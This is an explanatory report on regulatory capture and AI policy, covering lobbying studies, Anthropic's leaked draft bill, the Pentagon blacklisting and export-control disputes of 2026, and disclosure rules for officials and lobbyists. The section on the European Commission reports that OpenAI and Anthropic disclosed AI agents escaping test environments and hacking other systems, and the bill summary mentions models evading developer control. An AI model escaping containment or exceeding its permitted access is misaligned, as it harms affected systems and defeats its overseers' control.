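Most research on financial and telecom regulators examines whether they are lenient towards the companies they oversee, but Stigler thought industries would often prefer strict rules that keep new competitors out. Critics of AI policy make both complaints. Some say labs use their influence to get weak rules or none, while others say the largest labs want costly rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. It matters which is right because the first complaint is a reason for stricter rules and the second for fewer.

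### The case that labs want weak rules

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, before the US, the UK or the EU enforced any rules written for general-purpose AI, so the interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They said a company might win an exemption for itself, shift duties from the developer of a model to the businesses that use it, or persuade the government to rely on self-regulation. One expert pointed to attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

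Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means shaping which problems officials worry about and which solutions they consider before anyone drafts a rule. Examples included warnings that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China, and voluntary safety policies that officials might treat as the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than Congress does.

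The labs also had many chances to set the agenda. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier models, but it fails to pass laws on many subjects, so the hearings alone can't explain the lack of one.

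Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that American AI policy was already captured in 2024. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the study lacks the industry's own explanation of its motives.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The second complaint, that industry influence shuts out rivals, is often called "bootleggers and Baptists," after Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for a federal council in the 1970s, he expected companies to oppose costly rules, but some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He explained this by comparing it to the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them because they shut down legal competitors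 for a day.

R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, and the theory works just as well if all of them are. The advocates convince lawmakers that AI is dangerous, and the lawmakers then need technical help to write rules. The large companies that supply this help can steer the details so that most of the burden falls on others.

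Suppose a rule costs every lab $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lab with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% for a start-up with $100 million. The large lab gains overall if the rule protects more than $20 million of its annual profit from competitors.

R Street argues that fierce competition gives the leading companies a motive to seek rules that shut out rivals. Prices for generative AI, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind. But R Street gives no example of a large lab obtaining such a rule. It also objects to some proposals that would hurt the largest labs most, which those labs would have no commercial reason to support. These include a national pause on building data centres and a power to seize the assets of companies thought to be developing superintelligent AI.

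Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the White House and now works at OpenAI, shares R Street's distrust of a central AI regulator but is less worried about the labs. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition" in recent decades. He expects more trouble from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups could capture a regulator and press it to slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check the AI's work.

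Ball also explains how a rule meant for large labs could unintentionally come to burden small ones. A law might cover only models above a fixed threshold, which at first only the leading labs reach. As the technology gets cheaper, smaller companies cross it too and have to comply. Ball would therefore regulate frontier companies instead of individual models. Lawmakers could also raise the threshold over time, though he doubts that this would solve everything.

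The best reply to the bootlegger theory is that the price of training runs, rather than fees and paperwork, keeps rivals out of frontier AI. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply when a training run costs a billion dollars. A rule that cost $20 million to follow would add 2% to that bill. This argument is convincing for companies that want to compete at the frontier, but less so for those that build smaller models. Another expert said that labs were not seeking protection from competitors because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That may have been true in early 2024, but it no longer is. Only three of the interviews discussed effects on competition.

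Companies can also use the accusation of capture for their own benefit. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make it, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A firm that invests in many start-ups loses money if costly rules favour the largest labs, so it has a reason to warn about such rules whether or not the labs want them, though the warning could still be true.

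### Private regulators as an alternative

R Street and Ball both suggest letting private organisations regulate AI in competition with one another. In Ball's version, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit labs once a year. Labs that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing a model, unless the lab had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

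Labs might choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke that body's licence after a serious failure, which would remove the legal protection of every lab it had certified. This would deter a lab only if its expected loss exceeded what it saved from leniency. For example, a lenient body might save a lab $20 million a year, while the legal protection is worth $300 million. If the body has a 5% chance of losing its licence each year, the lab's expected annual loss is $15 million, so it still gains by choosing the lenient body. At 10%, the expected loss is $30 million, and the lab would do better with a stricter one.

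Ball accepts that these private bodies would need to hire people from the labs, some of whom would own shares in those labs. He suggests making staff sell such shares, limiting the proportion of staff from the industry and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards. The same ties would therefore reappear in the private bodies, where a journalist or member of Congress might find them harder to examine than in a government agency.

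R Street cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private governance that works. The agencies' poor record in rating mortgage debt before 2008 weakens that example, as does evidence that analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join.

### Counting influence in news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" that might enable capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype about AI. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles.

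The articles came from two very different samples. The first was 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that researchers had shared with one another because they concerned regulation and capture. For the second, the team searched Google News for articles from three periods around international AI summits. One of these periods also covered the final negotiations on the AI Act. The team kept only Reuters articles, filtered them by title and sampled 75.

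| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Articles with a revolving-door case | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |

The revolving-door figures count articles, six in the first sample and four in the second, so they don't estimate how many officials move to AI companies. The first figure is high partly because people interested in capture chose the articles, and the second depends on what Reuters considered news. AI companies clearly lobby, but the Reuters sample makes it look as if they hardly do.

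The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label that one of them still thought lacked evidence. This would have corrected simple oversights, but because the two agreed so little at first, another pair of readers could have reached a different total.

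One of the most common categories among the 249 instances covers companies that break existing laws, such as copyright and privacy laws, or interpret them in contentious ways. Breaking a law is not influence over regulation in the ordinary sense, because it leaves the law unchanged. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of the mechanisms affected a rule.

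The arguments they recorded are more useful for comparing the two complaints. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). Nearly all of the 11 recurring arguments favoured fewer, later or softer rules, which fits the view that the industry wants weak regulation. However, the team treated regulation mainly as a protection for the public, so the people who read the articles for it might not have labelled a large lab's call for strict licensing as capture.

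### Evidence in public comments

The November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues is more systematic. The table shows how much less evidence business comments cited, by type of source. A figure of 2 means twice as many citations as in a business comment of the same length, and an asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | Websites | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
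| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Civil society groups | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 1.5* | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Government bodies | 1.6* | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |

Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies submit informal comments and leave the legal arguments to their associations. A study of companies alone would therefore miss part of the industry's effort.

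Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Of the 779 organisations, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

None of this shows that companies have little influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so an agency may discuss a well-sourced comment at length without acting on it. The citations also don't show whether a company asked for stricter or looser rules.

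### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
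- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test labs and their models periodically. Labs could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the results.
- Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.
- The bill would override some state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption.

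The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers, because a model could make it much easier to build a biological weapon months before anyone tried, and the government might struggle to prove an imminent risk before release. The rule on fees is also weaker than it looks, because an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on this year's results may still want the lab's business next year.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that Anthropic's bill could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Anthropic had an interest in limiting the government's power to stop models, since the government had forced it to withdraw two in June. According to Stanciuc (2026),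 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company promised to rewrite part of the draft.

Anthropic's account of the draft changed. In October a spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had been promoting since June and called them "sensible policies". In December Dario Amodei said he had not read the draft, that congressional offices had asked for it and that his team had gone further than intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

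The reaction does not fit well with Yandle's theory, in which the Baptists and the bootleggers support the same law, because the safety advocates attacked a bill that a large lab had written. The complaint about weak rules fits better, though a weak rule can also burden competitors. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a rule costs them almost nothing but forces competitors to spend money. Anthropic's draft could work this way if the company already arranges most of the testing that the bill would require.

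Federal preemption of state AI laws could also help either start-ups or large labs. Fifty sets of state rules are harder for a start-up to follow than for a company with a large legal department, so a lab that wanted to burden small rivals might prefer to keep those rules. But some state laws, such as California's on frontier models, apply only to large developers, so overriding them would mainly help the large labs.

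### Political spending

Investors and labs have also spent money on elections, sometimes on opposing sides. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz said it would oppose candidates "who aim to kill America's advanced technological future". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Birhane and colleagues report pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. They also name Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as a founder of Leading the Future, but Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group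 that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The disagreement is real, but the labs don't divide neatly into those that want rules and those that don't. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and Anthropic paid for safety campaigning in the same year it circulated a bill that safety advocates disliked. Nothing public suggests that investors who own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic acted as a group. Such an investor may have little reason to fund a contest between the two companies.

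### Whether rivals can capture policy together

Labs that disagree in public can still weaken AI rules, even without coordinating. Suppose Congress is considering four safety rules, and three labs each strongly oppose a different rule and support the other three. If lawmakers drop every rule that any lab strongly opposes, only one survives, yet each lab can truthfully say that it supported most of the package.

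This would be hard to call joint capture under Carpenter and Moss's strict test, which requires intent, because each lab meant to remove only one of the three rules. At most, there would be three separate cases of capture, each needing its own proof that the lab's pressure worked and that the lost rule would have served the public.

AI companies can influence regulation jointly through trade associations. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study said that these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that larger companies might have more control over the associations' decisions. A lab could therefore support a rule under its own name while paying dues to an association that opposes it.

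Public disagreement between labs can also make it harder for the industry to capture regulators. If one lab tells Congress that a safety test is impossible and another already runs it, lawmakers don't need much expertise to see that the first lab is wrong. Politicians who support strict rules can get campaign money from labs that agree with them, as Anthropic's gift shows.

OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied together for new federal requirements to cover Meta and SpaceXAI as well. This would raise their rivals' costs, as the bootlegger theory predicts. But those rivals are huge and could easily afford to comply, and a regulator with no ties to any lab would probably want to cover them too.

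## How well the earlier findings predict the oversight of AI labs

In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic from military work, forced it to withdraw its best models for 19 days, and asked OpenAI to hold back a new model. The administration had promised to leave the industry alone, and each lab had hired more than a dozen former senior officials. Most research on banks, broadcasters and phone companies is about whether officials are too soft on industry, so these events are a good test of how far that research applies to AI.

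### Five predictions from other industries

| Earlier finding | Prediction for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Rating analysts favoured companies they were about to join, and SEC accountants missed errors at their old firms' clients | Model testers go easier on labs that recently employed them or may soon hire them |
| Officials can drop a case without leaving a public trace | Labs get more lenient treatment where decisions are secret and officials have wide discretion |
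| Companies that knew Timothy Geithner gained value during the 2008 crisis | In an AI emergency, officials turn to executives they know, and those executives' labs do better |
| Party predicted FCC commissioners' votes better than their past jobs did | Politics affects decisions about labs more than officials' careers do |
| State-owned phone companies charged newcomers more, unless the regulator was independent | A government that wants something from a lab lets this affect its oversight, unless the overseers are independent |

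The prediction about secrecy has the weakest support, because researchers can rarely study decisions that nobody publishes.

### What is different about AI

Expertise is scarcer in AI than in banking or telecom. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. It also reports that CAISI has a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year. This leaves CAISI more dependent on the labs.

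The labs also pay partly in shares, which can be worth far more than a salary, so the prospect of a future job is a much stronger incentive in AI. If a tester could get a job that comes with $5 million of shares, raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point is worth $50,000. For an official who would earn $85,000 a year more in the private sector, the same increase is worth $850 for each year in the job.

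A bank examiner has thousands of possible employers, but someone who tests frontier models has only a few, and those few make most of the models being tested. Much of the testing is voluntary. CAISI cannot fine labs, so a lenient tester would look less hard for problems instead of waiving a fine. Testers may also stay polite to keep their access, as examiners at the New York Fed did.

National security may be the biggest difference between AI and the industries studied earlier. The US government buys AI for its armed forces and controls exports of it, so it can punish a lab without using a regulator. Officials can keep their evidence secret, and courts often defer to them. None of the banking or telecom studies covers an agency in this position. CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that the revolving door's effects vary even among ordinary agencies, contrasting research on the SEC with research on the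 patent office.

### Patent examiners and the law firms that hired them

A patent examiner is probably the closest parallel to a government model tester. Both are technical specialists who judge a private party's work and could soon earn more by joining the other side. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about 1.02 million American patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them, and traced where those examiners went next.

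The firms that hired the most patent examiners were all law firms, which write applications for inventors and argue with the examiner about them. Any favouritism therefore went to the inventors' lawyers rather than directly to companies like Google, whose names did not appear on the cover sheets that examiners sent out.

The study describes an examiner's decision with a short equation:

y = θx + η + ε

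Here y is the protection the examiner grants to a firm's application, and x is how much the examiner wants to work for that firm. The other two terms are the protection the examiner thinks the application deserves. Capture means that θ is above zero. But η can be linked to x. An examiner who admires a firm's applications may approve more of them and also want to work there, even if θ is zero.

The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical units, so examiners could not pick easy ones from a favoured firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann also adjusted for how readily each examiner granted patents in general and how often each firm's applications succeeded.

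Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. For example, a firm that would normally win 67 of 100 applications would win about 76. Grant rates were also 6.2% to 11% higher for firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did. The advantage for future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.

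The most persuasive test uses the colleges that examiners attended, because people often return to live near their old college. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their colleges, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. The quality of the applications can't explain the preference, because the examiners had chosen their colleges before they saw any applications.

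The favoured patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. The patents that the departing examiners granted to other firms received about 6% to 9% more citations than those their colleagues granted, so these examiners were not bad at their jobs. This resembles what Kempf found among rating analysts. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that the favouritism did not require a deal, because an examiner may just avoid annoying a firm that could soon offer a job.

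This is strong evidence for the prediction about future employers, but model testers may have less room to be lenient than patent examiners. Junior examiners decide largely alone because their supervisors are too busy to check much. Testers usually work in teams, and thousands of outsiders start looking for flaws as soon as a model comes out, so a lenient report could embarrass its writers within days. But the labs are hiring fast and paying very well, and patent examiners were most lenient when firms were hiring.

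Like an official who hopes to return to venture capital, a tester who might work for any of the labs could be slightly too lenient with all of them, and comparing the labs would not reveal this bias.

### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

The Trump administration began by removing rules, including the requirement that labs share safety test results with the government. This fits the view that politics matters most, since the president had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order.

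The first big clash with a lab was over a contract. Anthropic let national security agencies use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but Anthropic refused.

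On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. No American company had ever received this label before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. (The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration.)

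Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The courts disagreed about his motive. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

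On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

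### The June order and the export controls

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and the White House started talking to the company again. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took his concern seriously and helped reopen contact, according to Axios. Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that she had arranged to see Amodei.

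In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal analysis site, pointed out that the order cited no law that would allow such a requirement, so it could hardly have imposed one.

Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model without the order. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said this forced it to switch both models off for everyone. Officials had first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which cites Axios.

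News reports give different reasons for the controls, which could both be true. Axios reported that the controls followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

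Amazon's role fits poorly with the theory that investors shield their labs. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, yet its warning led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best products. The two companies also compete, but no public evidence suggests that this motivated the warning.

Commerce relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

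### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Before the controls on Anthropic had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June, and Sam Altman called it "bad news". The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July, although the White House later said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

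Critics from different political camps said the government was now licensing models without admitting it. One was the Foundation for American Innovation, Dean Ball's right-wing think tank, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed a failure to hire experts and called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but refused to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Axios, it covers only closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define "state of the art". Industry sources told Semafor that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for reviews because they knew too little about them. Critics quoted by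 Nolan (2026) feared that the secrecy would let Washington decide which labs got a head start. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal. That month, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration in support of CAISI's research.

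### How the predictions did

The prediction that politics matters more than careers was the most accurate. According to MeriTalk, Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic, before the tie could influence anything. But party did not predict policy well. A Republican administration that opposed regulation intervened in releases more directly than Biden's had. The FCC studies covered commissioners who voted on familiar questions for years, while the officials responding to Mythos faced a new problem on which their party had no settled position.

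The Pentagon dispute fits the prediction about a government's own interests. The department wanted fewer limits on a product it was buying, and it punished the supplier that refused. In the phone markets, governments tended to protect companies they owned. The Pentagon was a customer, not an owner, but in both cases the government's interest affected how it treated competitors. CAISI was too weak to resist because its budget was small, its directors kept changing, and officials could stop it from publishing. The export controls are less clear evidence because the security concern may have been real. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same.

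The crisis prediction was only moderately accurate. After Mythos, the White House turned to the labs' executives and let some companies see rules that it hid from others. But Amodei had access to the president's chief of staff in April and lost his best models in June. Geithner had known his connections for years, which may matter more than a few meetings between people who had recently been in court against each other.

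Secrecy and discretion did not make the visible decisions lenient, and they seem to have made punishment easier, if Judge Lin's reading of the Pentagon's motives is right. Unlike a ban, though, a decision to leave a model alone is usually hidden from the public. If officials quietly cleared five weak models and blocked one strong one, only the block would make the news. The record therefore can't show whether secret decisions were lenient on average.

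The prediction about individual testers is almost impossible to check because CAISI doesn't publish who tested which model, and its reports are on hold. Budd's letter cites a critical evaluation that CAISI had published of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that CAISI's testers are unlikely to join. The patent study would lead us to expect this criticism, but the models may have deserved it, and American officials have other reasons to criticise a Chinese competitor.

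### Why Anthropic's hires did not protect it

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Former senior Biden officials hired, by August 2026 | 22 | 14 |
| Links to Trump's administrations | Dean Ball, from July | Chris Liddell, on the board from February; lobbyists at Ballard Partners |
| Military contract | Signed one for classified systems | Refused to allow two uses |
| Newest model | Limited preview for 12 days | Offline for 19 days |
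| Pentagon blacklist | No | Yes |

OpenAI had more former officials and got gentler treatment, but this is weak evidence that the former officials helped. Their closest contacts had lost power when Biden left office, and some officials under Trump may have held the connection against the lab.

The hires were also poorly placed to help. Former officials help most with technical, obscure decisions, because they can explain how an agency works or arrange a meeting with the person who drafts a rule. But Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic in public, and cabinet members do not need a job at a lab. A friendly civil servant or a well-connected lobbyist could not easily have reversed such a decision.

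A lab can also gain ties because it is in trouble. Anthropic appointed Liddell after its quarrel with David Sacks had become public, and the quarrel probably led to the appointment. Comparing political appointments with later punishment could therefore wrongly suggest that the appointments cause trouble. The same hires may also have helped without preventing the punishment. Anthropic got its models back within three weeks, and it is unclear how long that would have taken without its contacts.

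With only two labs, the harsher treatment would fall on the one with fewer hires half the time even if hires made no difference. The two labs also differed in other ways. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, announced a model with alarming hacking skills and declined a request to pause a release. Two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit its own release. Any of these differences could explain the outcome, even if board seats, investors and jobs had no effect. The blacklist and the export controls also came from one administration in a single dispute, so they are not two independent tests.

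### The European Commission's approach

The Commission appears to be treating OpenAI and Anthropic alike. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

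The AI Act, a published law, sets out what the Commission can demand and how much it can fine. The concern is the models' behaviour. The labs' American hires probably have little influence in Brussels, and neither lab has refused to sell weapons software to the Commission. This fits the idea that clear rules and some distance between regulators and companies leave less room for favouritism.

The investigations had not formally begun, however, and some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts the tests outside the Act. The Commission also has its own interests, because European governments want their own AI companies to succeed. Meta disclosed a similar breach in August, according to Nolan, but the reports of the planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. There may be a good legal reason for leaving Meta out, but if there isn't, the Commission may be less even-handed than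 it looks.

### What a proper test would need

The patent study worked because researchers could see who made each decision, whom it affected and where the official worked next. An equivalent study of AI would need a record of every government test of a model, including tests that led to no action. The record would have to include the testers' names, their past and later employers, what they tried, what they found and what they asked the lab to change.

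They would also need a way to judge whether a test was too soft. They could use serious flaws that outsiders find after release, much as Kempf used later corrections to judge credit ratings. If testers missed more of these flaws in their future employers' models than in other models, leniency would be a likely explanation. Assigning testers to labs at random, where their skills allow it, would rule out the possibility that those models were harder to test.

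Even with perfect records, researchers might not be able to detect the effect of ties, because there are few frontier models. Suppose a tie raised the share of tests that find no serious problem from 67% to 76%, an increase about as large as the effect on patents. Researchers would need about 390 tests by people with ties and 390 by people without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the usual sample-size formula. If 40 models were tested each year, half by each group, this would take almost 20 years.

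A quicker method would be to have two institutes test the same model separately. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI already test some of the same labs' models. If one institute's staff had close ties to a lab and the other's did not, researchers could compare how many flaws each found, as Cornaggia and colleagues did with two rating agencies. Because both institutes would test the same model, differences between labs would not affect the comparison, and researchers would need far fewer models. The institutes would have to use similar tools and get the same access, and neither could see the other's results until both had finished.

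## What current disclosure rules reveal and leave out

Nobody keeps the records needed to test AI oversight properly, but officials, lobbyists and listed companies must already report some of their ties. Each rule covers one kind of tie, and most rules are older than the labs. A technicality, such as an adviser's salary or the class of shares an investor owns, often determines whether the public can see a tie.

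### Officials' investments and job plans

Senior US officials file a public financial report, Form 278e, within 30 days of taking office, by 15 May each year and within 30 days of leaving. They list their assets, debts, outside positions and agreements about future jobs, along with the assets of their spouses and dependent children. They must also report most share trades worth more than $1,000 within 45 days. The president files these reports too, although section 208 doesn't apply to him.

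Disclosure reports cited in Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) show that Trump's investment accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares on 6 January 2026. A week later, his administration loosened export controls on Nvidia's sales to China. The reports can't show who chose the trade or why. They also give values only in broad ranges. For example, Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, held cryptocurrency worth between $159,000 and $485,000.

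Less senior staff whose work affects companies, and most special government employees, file a confidential report called Form 450. Ethics officers read it, but the public can't get it even with a freedom of information request. Filers name their investments without giving values, so an ethics officer has to ask to tell a $2,000 stake from a $20 million one.

A special government employee must file a public financial disclosure form only if the job pays at a rate of at least about $150,000 a year and lasts more than 60 days in a calendar year. David Sacks took no salary, which is probably why his report is confidential. Salary is a reasonable proxy for seniority among career staff, but the salary threshold also gives an unpaid billionaire more privacy than a civil servant earning $160,000.

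Disclosure rules reveal less about the jobs officials take after leaving government. Officials who file the public form must tell their ethics office within three working days of starting talks with a possible employer, but the government doesn't publish that notice. After their final report, they generally don't have to tell anyone where they work. Dean Ball, for example, joined OpenAI too long after leaving the White House for the move to appear in any such report. Because these later jobs generally go unreported, the Revolving Door Project had to build its list of former Biden officials from professional biographies.

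### Ethics waivers and recusals

An agency that grants an ethics waiver must give a copy to anyone who asks, but it has no deadline for posting the waiver online. Outsiders may therefore not know it exists, as may have happened in the months before the White House posted Sacks's AI waiver.

By July 2026 the Trump administration had issued more than 250 waivers, according to an investigation by the news site NOTUS that Raw Story summarises. In one, the SEC let an investigator keep shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and blacked out the investigator's name. The SEC official who signed it judged the stake too small to affect the person's work, but Craig Holman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who reviewed the waiver, said the shares were a "significant" part of the investigator's assets. Without a name, outsiders can't check which cases the person worked on. NOTUS found only one other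 hidden name in more than 16,600 ethics filings.

The number of waivers is a poor measure of how common conflicts are, because an official who recuses doesn't need a waiver. The Office of Government Ethics publishes the recusal promises of nominees who need Senate confirmation, but most AI advisers don't need confirmation. The public knows the terms of Paul Christiano's recusal at CAISI because the OpenAI Foundation chose to announce them.

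### Lobbying reports

American lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists, report to Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter, and anyone can search the reports online. The reports give the amount spent, the bills and subjects, the lobbyists' names, and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. They don't name the officials contacted or give meeting dates. Lobbyists must disclose senior government posts they held in the previous 20 years, so the reports are also one of the few official records of people moving from government into lobbying.

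Many people who try to influence policy are never named in lobbying disclosures. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months. Suppose a lab's policy chief works 500 hours in a quarter. If they spend 90 hours (18%) on lobbying, the lab doesn't have to name them, although its reported lobbying spending should still include the cost of that time. If they spend 100 hours (20%), the lab has to name them. A chief executive who phones the president twice a month would fall far below the 20% threshold.

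Organisations have to join the EU's Transparency Register before they can meet senior Commission officials, and they update their entries once a year with their lobbying costs, staff numbers and the laws they are trying to influence. Since January 2025, Commission managers as well as commissioners have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. In this respect the EU system is better than the American one, because it shows who met whom and when. But the register doesn't cover lobbying of national governments, which negotiate EU laws alongside the Parliament. Any talks that Cédric O had with French ministers about the AI Act would not have appeared in it. Britain's register is narrower still, covering only consultants who lobby for clients, not a lab's own staff.

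### Advisory bodies

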